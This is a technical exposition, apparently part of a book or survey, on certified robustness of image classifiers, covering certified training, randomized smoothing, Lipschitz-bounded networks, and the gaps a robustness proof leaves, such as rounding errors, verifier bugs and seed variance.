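Verifiers can rarely prove that adversarially trained image classifiers are robust, so some researchers design classifiers to make such proofs possible. Certified training changes the loss so that the network becomes easier to verify. Randomized smoothing works with almost any network and takes a vote over its answers on noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz-bounded networks have layers that limit how fast the logits can change, so a large enough gap between the top logit and the others proves robustness.

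### An upper bound on the worst loss

While adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, certified training lowers an upper bound. To get this bound, the program calculates a lower bound m_j on the required class's lead over each other class j, and then computes the cross-entropy loss as if all the leads took their lowest values at once:

upper-bound loss = log(1 + the sum of e^(−m_j) over all classes j other than the required one).

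If the result is below log 2 (about 0.69), the sum is below 1, so every m_j is positive and the network is locally robust at that training image.

For the small network at ε = 1, interval bounds show that the logit of A is at least 0.1 and the logit of B is at most 4. The margin is therefore at least −3.9, and the loss is at most 3.92. The true worst-case loss is 2.04, and PGD started from the centre reaches a loss of only 0.64.

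The bound is much too high, but training can still use it because it depends on h2, the unit that causes the error. The upper limit on B comes from the corner (1, 1), where h2 is on, so the gradient reaches the weights of h2. If training lowers the constant in h2 from −1.6 to −2, the unit is off throughout the square and the upper-bound loss falls from 3.92 to 0.64. The new bound proves that the network is locally robust at (0, 0). Training on the attacked input (−1, −1) could not have changed h2.

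### Interval training

Gowal and colleagues (2019) introduced the simplest version of certified training, which uses interval bounds. It takes little more computation than ordinary training, but it is unstable if it starts at the full radius.

But the intervals can widen at every layer. The unit in the introduction's example, which sums 3,072 pixel values, can move by 4.8 in either direction at ε = 8/255. If a unit in the next layer sums 1,000 such units with weights of average size 0.05, its interval can extend 240 in either direction. After a few more layers, the bound is almost unrelated to the true loss, and the easiest way to lower it is to shrink the weights until the network's output barely changes with its input.

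Engineers therefore increase ε gradually during training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained CIFAR-10 networks for 160 passes through the data with a target radius of 2/255. The first pass used the ordinary loss. The radius then rose from zero to its target over 80 passes and stayed there for the rest of training. While ε is small, the intervals are narrow and the bound is close to the actual loss, so the network can learn to tell the classes apart before it has to keep its intervals narrow over a large ball.

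Gowal and colleagues also shifted the weight from one loss to the other during this phase, by minimising

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · upper-bound loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

Later researchers dropped this step as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues tested it again and found that it matters a great deal for interval training. Another improvement, from 2021, is to start the network with weights small enough that the intervals don't explode early in training.

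### Why looser bounds can train better

In practice, linear bounds usually produce worse networks than intervals do, even though linear bounds are tighter and would be expected to produce better ones. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work.

First, tighter bounds can make the loss harder to minimise. For example, a verifier may bound a ReLU unit from below with h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z, whichever fits better. A tiny change in one weight can switch the verifier from one line to the other and make the bound jump, which gives gradient descent misleading slopes. Interval bounds vary continuously with the weights.

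The second explanation is that interval training produces networks on which intervals are fairly tight. The previous section added two units, h3 and h4, whose effects on the output always cancel. At ε = 0.85 they lower the small network's linear bound by 0.5 and its interval bound by 1.7, because the interval bound doesn't account for the cancellation at all. Interval training therefore penalizes large weights in such units much more than linear-bound training does. Once these units are gone, the network is easier to verify by any method.

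This pressure limits what the network can compute, because it keeps the network from relying on large effects that cancel. Interval training alone tends to give low accuracy even on unaltered images.

### Mixing the bound with an attack

The most successful recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds. SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, first runs PGD to find a damaging input. It then calculates interval bounds over a small box around that input. These bounds stay much narrower than bounds over the whole ball would. If the attack ends near the edge of the ball, SABR moves the box inwards until it fits.

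MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · loss at the attacked input + α · upper-bound loss.

On the small network at ε = 1, an α of about 0.43 would give the true worst loss of 2.04. Nobody knows the right value for a real network, so researchers choose α by trial. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

Both methods give up the guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound. Suppose SABR uses a box of radius 0.1 on the small network. PGD from the centre places the box over the square between −1 and −0.8 in each input, where h2 is always off and the loss is at most 0.64. SABR would then miss the error at (1, 1), just as adversarial training does. MTL-IBP's loss still includes the bound over the whole square, so its gradient reaches h2. With either method, a low training loss doesn't prove robustness, so the engineer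 needs to run a verifier after training to check whether the network is robust.

### How much can be proved in 2026

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks behind one of the hardest benchmarks in the 2026 verification contest. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, trained the networks with recent certified-training methods. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, the standard design in this field, and the wide version has more units in each layer. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest possible true robust accuracy.

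| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
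| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. Because of these timeouts, the wide CIFAR-10 network could still be the more robust of the two at 2/255, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could add only 1.34 points to the first network's certified accuracy, so any large improvement has to come from better networks.

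Longer time limits also bring diminishing returns. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change which settings came out best. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. (They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but this example is closer to sixfold.)

Certified training suits an engineer who needs a deterministic proof in the maximum norm at a small radius and can use a fairly small network. It is less suitable if she needs a proof for every new input after deployment, because verification with splitting is too slow for real-time use, as De Palma acknowledges. A quick interval check would still succeed on some inputs.

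### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every certified-training method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy. Most papers compare results from one combination of settings with one result from each rival method, so a new method can look better only because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the methods the same way. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings and kept those that no other combination beat on both accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. The table gives these two measures, in that order, for CIFAR-10. The last column shows one search result that compares well with the published one.

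| ε | Method | Published earlier | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval training | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| 8/255 | Interval training | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |

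At a radius of 8/255, much of the apparent progress disappears. In the published results, MTL-IBP beats interval training by 4.4 points in accuracy on unaltered images and by half a point in certified accuracy. After the search, it leads by 2.7 points on unaltered images and is slightly behind in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has improved only marginally at this radius since the first interval method.

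The newer methods have an advantage at small radii. At 2/255, both still have a certified accuracy more than eight percentage points higher than interval training. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the search increased MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy from 8.2 points to 9.7. Kaulen and colleagues say progress at these radii is greater than people had assumed.

All these figures somewhat overstate performance on new images, because researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using held-out training images instead, the results on the test set were almost always worse. The proofs for the individual test images are still valid, but the verifier could probably prove a smaller percentage of new images robust.

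### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate than certifiably trained ones and resist attacks better. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses them as teachers. The new network (the student) has the same architecture as its teacher and trains on a mixture of attack and interval bounds, much as in MTL-IBP. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's.

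He trained each student six times, with and without the teacher, and averaged the results:

| Dataset and ε | Unaltered images, without and with teacher | Certified, without and with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

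The gains are modest but consistent, except in certified accuracy at 8/255, where the change is well within the variation between runs. The teachers themselves were almost impossible to verify. At 2/255, the verifier proved the teacher robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% for the student. A teacher trained only on unaltered images helped less, so the student seems to benefit from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

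Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden layer. The teacher is given the original image and the student the attacked one. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. In their side-by-side test at 2/255, it beat CC-Dist by 65.20% to 59.80%, but De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-Dist. Most of that 5.4-point gap therefore probably comes from the choice of teacher and other settings.

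### Randomized smoothing

An engineer can also use randomized smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged. She adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the class that gets the most votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version from Cohen and colleagues (2019), which uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel.

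Let p be the probability that the network outputs A on a noisy copy of the image x. Suppose an adversary moves the image by a Euclidean distance r. The noisy copies of the new image follow the same distribution, with its centre shifted by r. To guarantee that A still wins the vote, we need to know how far the probability of A can fall.

How far the probability of A falls depends on the network, so we look for the worst one. The ratio of an input's likelihood under the old distribution to its likelihood under the new one depends only on how far the input lies along the direction of the move. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the probability of A falls the most if the network outputs A exactly on the inputs where this ratio is highest. These inputs all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.

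Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the network to answer A with probability p around the original image, the flat boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from it. After the move, the boundary is closer by r, so the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p). A therefore wins the vote at every input within the Euclidean radius

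R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The argument uses no information about the network except p, so it applies to networks of any size or design, including transformers, which are hard to check with ordinary verifiers.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it from votes. Jung and Szyller used σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, with 100 votes to pick the class and another 10,000 to estimate p. They allowed an error probability of 0.001. If all 10,000 votes agree, p may still be slightly below 1. The lowest value of p that would produce a unanimous vote with probability 0.001 is

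0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.99931,

and Φ⁻¹ of this is about 3.20, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 3.20 = 0.80. If only 99% of the votes agree, the radius falls to about 0.55. If the lower bound on p is below one half, the classifier abstains.

For a fixed σ, the number of votes limits the certified radius. With noise of σ = 0.25, the small network answers A on a noisy copy of (0, 0) with probability 0.9999998. Using this exact value of p, the formula would give a radius of 1.27, the true Euclidean distance to the boundary. But 10,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.80, and 100,000 votes at most 0.95.

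The radius of 0.80 is in the Euclidean norm, while 8/255 is in the maximum norm, so the two can't be compared directly. Changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by t produces a change of Euclidean length √3,072 × t, or about 55t. The largest maximum-norm ball inside the Euclidean ball of radius 0.80 therefore has a radius of only about 3.7/255. Covering the maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, σ would then have to be at least 0.54, more than half the range from black to white, and few networks could recognise much in images that noisy. Smoothing is therefore much better suited to Euclidean perturbations than to maximum-norm ones.

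### What the vote guarantees

The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single prediction by the network. Suppose the network misclassifies one noisy copy in a thousand. With σ = 0.25, the exact formula gives the vote a radius of 0.77, but the network may still have a counterexample very close to the original image. An engineer who certifies the vote but then runs the network only once per input to save time loses the guarantee.

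The guarantee is also probabilistic. For each image, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the votes give too high a lower bound on p, in which case the stated radius may be too large. On average, this could affect up to ten of every 10,000 certificates. The error comes from an unlucky sample, and it doesn't give an adversary a 0.1% chance of success against a correct certificate. The proof applies to the vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed classifier uses a finite number, so it has to abstain when the vote is too close to be reliable.

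Training with noise is useful here because it raises p. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was trained only on clean images. But the certificate comes from the vote. Without the vote, noise training is only data augmentation and guarantees nothing, and a simple attack still broke the noise-trained networks in Sutton and colleagues' tests.

Lin and colleagues say the vote usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network for each certificate, which is a problem on small devices. Smoothing suits someone who has a large network, cares about Euclidean perturbations, and can accept both the computation and a small chance of error.

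Some recent methods build on smoothing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.75, at least 5.2 percentage points above the methods it compares against. It also reports 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. The standard formula would need about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes to certify that radius, so the method must rely on a further argument. Anyone who uses its figures should check that argument.

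### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Suppose a network has a Lipschitz constant L, so that moving the input by a distance r in the maximum norm can change each logit by at most L · r. The required class's logit can fall by L · r while another rises by the same amount, so the margin m can shrink by at most 2L · r. The network is therefore locally robust at every radius below

m / (2L).

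If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of logits in the Euclidean norm, a perturbation of size r can change the difference between two logits by at most √2 · L · r, so the radius is m / (√2 · L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for the general p-norm.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite L, but finding a useful value is difficult. Calculating the smallest valid L is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but usually gives far too large a value. In the small network, the first layer can double a change in the inputs and the second can multiply it by 10, so the product is 20. With the margin of 1.1 at (0, 0), this proves robustness only up to a radius of 1.1/40,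 or about 0.03, while the true radius is 0.9.

Researchers therefore design the layers so that the product is small. For the Euclidean norm, they use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its norm. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does any stack of them. Many of these networks replace the ReLU with a function such as the absolute value. A ReLU removes differences between inputs by turning all negative numbers into zero, and later layers with a constant of 1 can't amplify the differences that remain.

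With L fixed, the network can no longer increase its margin by multiplying all its logits by 100. Training that increases the margin therefore also increases the certified radius. If we ignore rounding errors, computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division. Lipschitz networks are therefore the natural choice for a system that needs a deterministic certificate for every input as it arrives.

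SortNet, from 2022, applies this idea to the maximum norm. Each unit shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add to at most 1. If no input to the unit changes by more than t, its output can't change by more than t, so L is 1. At a radius of 8/255, a correctly classified image is certified if its margin exceeds 16/255.

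On CIFAR-10, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at radius 8/255 and an accuracy of 54.84% on unaltered images. De Palma lists this as the best certified result at that radius, as do Melis and colleagues. The best ReLU network in their comparisons reaches 35.84%, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At smaller radii the order reverses. SortNet certifies 56.94% at 2/255, about nine points less than the best network in the 2026 contest's table, and its accuracy on unaltered images is almost 16 points lower.

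These networks can also be very large. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, a Euclidean ball of that radius contains a maximum-norm ball of radius only about 0.7/255. This is less than one step of brightness per pixel, so the result doesn't certify robustness at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255.

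### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is thus about 40%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network kept about 74% accuracy under attack. The two figures come from different networks, and the second network is much larger and trained on many generated images, so the 34-point difference is not an estimate of how many more images a better attack would break.

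De Palma's teacher and student make a fairer comparison, because they have the same design. These are the results at 8/255:

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma's teacher, adversarially trained | 78.16% | 41.62% | none of 500 images |
| De Palma's student, certified training | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not listed here | 40.39% |
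| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | about 94% | about 74% | no proofs |

The teacher's and student's accuracies under attack differ by only about five points. The verifier had 600 seconds for each image, and failing to prove robustness in that time doesn't show that the classifier isn't robust there. The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore still be anywhere from nearly zero to 41.62%.

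Some comparisons are certain even though the networks differ. SortNet is robust on at least 40.39% of the test images and the student on at most 36.80%, so SortNet is more robust at this radius. The teacher can be at most 1.23 percentage points more robust than SortNet, however well it withstands future attacks.

We can't draw such a conclusion about the 2024 network, because nobody has a useful lower bound on its robust accuracy. Later attacks have usually lowered the measured robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few points, so the 2024 network is probably robust on more images than SortNet is. It also misclassifies only about 6% of unaltered images, compared with about 45% for SortNet.

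## What a proof of local robustness leaves uncovered

Each proof behind a certified accuracy figure covers one network, one input and one perturbation set. People usually want to draw broader conclusions about untested images or a product in use. Whether the proofs support those conclusions depends on which inputs and changes they cover, whether they hold for the deployed program, whether the verifier has a bug, and whether anyone has retrained the network since.

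### Inputs nobody has checked

A proof at one test image doesn't extend to the next one, so certified accuracy on a test sample is only an estimate for new images. Ladner and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.49% for a CIFAR-10 network, which was evaluated on 10,000 test images. The standard error is √(0.3549 × 0.6451 / 10,000), or 0.48 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.9 points. With 100 test images, the margin would be about ±9 points.

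This calculation assumes that new images come from the same source as the test images, and that nobody used the test images to choose the network. For example, it doesn't apply to images taken at dusk if all the test images show daylight.

Some inputs can also have a certified radius far below the average. In their audit, Jung and Szyller added mislabelled images, called canaries, to the training set. A smoothed classifier had an average certified radius of 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries (in the Euclidean norm), yet its robust accuracy on the test set fell by less than a percentage point when they added the canaries. On a network trained with interval and linear bounds, about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified radius of zero. Small radii are unsurprising here because the chosen canaries were probably near a decision boundary, but someone who expects unusual inputs can't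 assume that those inputs will have the average radius.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

A system can run the verifier on every input it receives instead of relying on a sample. Suppose it receives x and proves that every input within ε of x gets the same class. If an adversary made x by changing some original by at most ε, then the original is also within ε of x, so the network gives it the same class. This holds even if the original is unavailable, but the proof doesn't show that the class is correct.

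In the small network with ε = 0.3, the point (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4 from the boundary, so the proof succeeds and the network assigns class A to any original input that could have been perturbed to that point. The point (0.8, 0.8) is only 0.1 from the boundary, so the property is false there. The original input might have been (0.6, 0.6), which gets A, or (1, 1), which gets B.

When the proof fails, the system has to abstain or ask a person, which an adversary can exploit. With ε = 0.5, an adversary cannot change the class of (0, 0), whose robust radius is 0.9. But the adversary can move it to (0.5, 0.5), which is less than 0.5 from the boundary, and so force the system to abstain. The system is guaranteed to answer under such an attack only if the original input has a robust radius of at least 2ε, twice the radius it certifies.

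The check also has to be fast, which favours Lipschitz-bounded networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) certified each input in milliseconds on an ordinary processor, including those in a test set of 500,000 physics measurements.

### Changes outside the ball

Turning a single black pixel white changes its values by 1, which is about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. A person might not notice the change, but a certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover it. On the small network, the proof at ε = 0.8 around (0, 0) is correct, but raising x1 alone to 1.9 changes the class to B.

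Slightly shifting or rotating a photograph that contains a sharp edge between black and white turns some black pixels white, so the new image is also far outside the ball. A photograph with a printed patch, like the stop sign with a sticker, is far outside it too.

An engineer can write a separate specification for such changes. For one known pixel, she lets its three colour values range from 0 to 1 and fixes every other value in the image, which gives an ordinary box. Covering a change to any one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,024 such queries, and covering changes to any two pixels takes 523,776. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions, each with 75 free values. A proof for one position would cover every possible pattern there, but I expect such proofs to be hard because the free values vary so widely.

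Rotations are harder to specify, because the pixels follow a curve as the camera turns. For each camera movement, the MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 verification contest records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and gives the verifier the box of all images within those ranges. The box contains every real view from the movement, along with many images that no camera could take. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

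Another benchmark uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of MNIST digits. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 instances and found counterexamples for the other 8. These proofs cover the slanted digits that the generative model can produce, which may not include every slanted digit a person could write.

Even inside the ball, a proof shows only that the classifier outputs the required class. That class can be wrong, as it was for some of the MNIST digits that people relabelled.

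### Real numbers and the program that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the precision and on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

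Rounding can also make the small network violate a property that has been proved for it. Suppose we add 2²⁴ to the constant in h1 and subtract half of that from the logit of A. Over the real numbers, this changes no output near (0, 0), and the margin at (−0.8, −0.8) is still 0.3. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so the constant becomes 2²⁴ + 2. If the program adds the two inputs together first, h1 rounds to 2²⁴, the logit of A is 0, and A ties with B. If it adds the inputs to the constant one at a time, rounding removes each one and the logit of A is 1. The proof at ε = 0.8 is correct over the real numbers, but the program that adds the two inputs together first violates the property.

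Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in image classifiers without touching the weights. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. The search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove robustness, so that darkening it very slightly more makes the proof fail.
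2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ball with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that input, staying in the ball, until the real program misclassifies it.

They found such image pairs for each of five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a standard software library. They had to search separately for each version because each rounds differently. The method relies on images at the very edge of what the verifier can prove, so the results aren't evidence that a typical certificate is false.

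The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver. Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid this problem by rounding their bounds outwards. But even exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't guarantee that the deployed network is robust if that network rounds its calculations.

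Murray tested whether rounding errors can make a certificate false, using a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Such certifiers underestimate robustness, which leaves some room for rounding errors, but not always enough. On three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray's search found false certificates, though only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. An attack on the certified test images found none at the radii people normally use.

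The result was different when Murray altered the weights, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelling it in the output layer, much as in the example above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

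Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only under a particular precision or order of addition. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for the deployed versions. This is a serious concern for anyone who certifies a stranger's network. For a network that the engineer trained herself, Murray's results suggest that the practical risk is small, but they do not prove that the deployed network is robust.

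Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin, which must exceed the most it could fall in real arithmetic plus a bound on how far rounding could shift it anywhere in the ball. This stricter check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding before deployment recovered most of the loss. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound.

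Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. The 2026 contest allows no tolerance on the input, but this solves only part of the problem, because one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software computes the outputs, and it rounds too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may still pass in one environment and fail in another. Le and Cao cite a similar finding from the 2025 contest, where the same verification gave different answers on different hardware.

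### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have ordinary bugs. If a verifier wrongly reports a counterexample, anyone can find out by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to notice. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool could contradict it, because no participant could find a counterexample for any of the instances. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

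In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made it possible to catch such errors by planting counterexamples that attacks can't easily find. For each one, they picked a random point near the edge of a ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to keep the network correct on the rest of the ball. They kept only the counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find.

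They ended up with 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, so the misclassified regions were probably tiny. These networks are artificial, but they are direct evidence that a very strong attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists.

Three well-known verifiers reported false proofs:

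| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two networks with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One network with tanh units | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Two vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

The first two rows are for the versions that split units; splitting the inputs instead gave fewer false proofs. Both verifiers used the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap. Until its developers fixed this, an engineer who checked α,β-CROWN's answer with NeuralSAT would have found that they agreed, but this would have been very little evidence that the answer was correct, because both verifiers shared the error. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs on plain ReLU networks, the type researchers have studied most.

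The 2026 contest included 60 new instances of this kind. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them and Vibecheck for 39, while SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none. α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT eight. A penalty can mean a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample, and the contest's figures don't separate these. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties across the contest, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

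### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. Marabou does this with a tree that has one branch for each case it considered. For the small network at ε = 0.85, h1 is always on, and the tree needs only two branches:

- If h2 is off, a counterexample needs x1 + x2 ≤ −2.2, but the sum is never below −1.7.
- If h2 is on, a counterexample needs x1 + x2 ≥ 1.8, but the sum is never above 1.7.

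The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything and that each contains a contradiction. It can be a much simpler program than Marabou because it doesn't have to reproduce how Marabou found them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove their own code correct.

The verifiers themselves are usually too complex for anyone to prove correct, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out.

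The main obstacle to checkable proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by removing steps that aren't needed to reach the final contradiction. The contest's organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Such a proof removes most of the doubt about the verifier, but it still describes an ideal network that computes without rounding.

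### The next training run

A certificate applies only to the weights it was proved for. If an engineer retrains the network, even with the same data and settings, she has to verify the new weights from scratch, and the results may be very different.

Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They stopped each run at about 99.4% accuracy and ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per image. They did the same for their Mars frost classifier.

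| Dataset and ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so comparing accuracies would not reveal these differences. Le and Cao also list 11 papers on certified robustness that report improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. They argue that differences between seeds could explain gains of that size.

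The large spread in the MNIST figures reflects a moderate difference in the radius that networks withstand, because the test radius falls where the curve is steepest. Around ε = 0.007, the average share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference in radius of roughly 0.001, or about 14%. The spread also may not carry over to many of the papers Le and Cao list, because those papers used methods designed to make proofs succeed, while Le and Cao used ordinary training. Averaging several runs, as De Palma does, is still a sensible precaution.

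An engineer might train ten networks from different random seeds and keep the one proved robust on the most test images. The proofs are valid, but the network's certified accuracy on those images probably overestimates its certified accuracy on new ones, because she used the same images to choose it. Le and Cao checked whether the best seeds stay ahead by splitting the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so seeds that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. On Mars frost it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the radius, though with only 50 images in each half, chance alone would lower the correlation. The engineer can get an unbiased figure by choosing the network on one set of images and measuring its certified accuracy on another.

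### One claim, read closely

Suppose a supplier offers the CIFAR-10 network mentioned at the start of this section and advertises it as "35.49% certified robust at 8/255".

The supplier has proofs for 3,549 of 10,000 test images. The network classifies 57.19% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier ran out of time on 1.34%. So on about 20% of the images, the network classifies the unaltered image correctly but the verifier found a counterexample in the ball. If the buyer's images resemble CIFAR-10, she can expect to prove 34.6% to 36.4% of them robust, or slightly fewer if the supplier tuned the training on the test images. She would have to run the verifier on each new image herself, and the supplier allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

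The proofs cover changes of up to eight brightness steps in every colour value. They don't cover stickers, rotations or a single pixel turned white, so a buyer who expects such changes needs other evidence of robustness.

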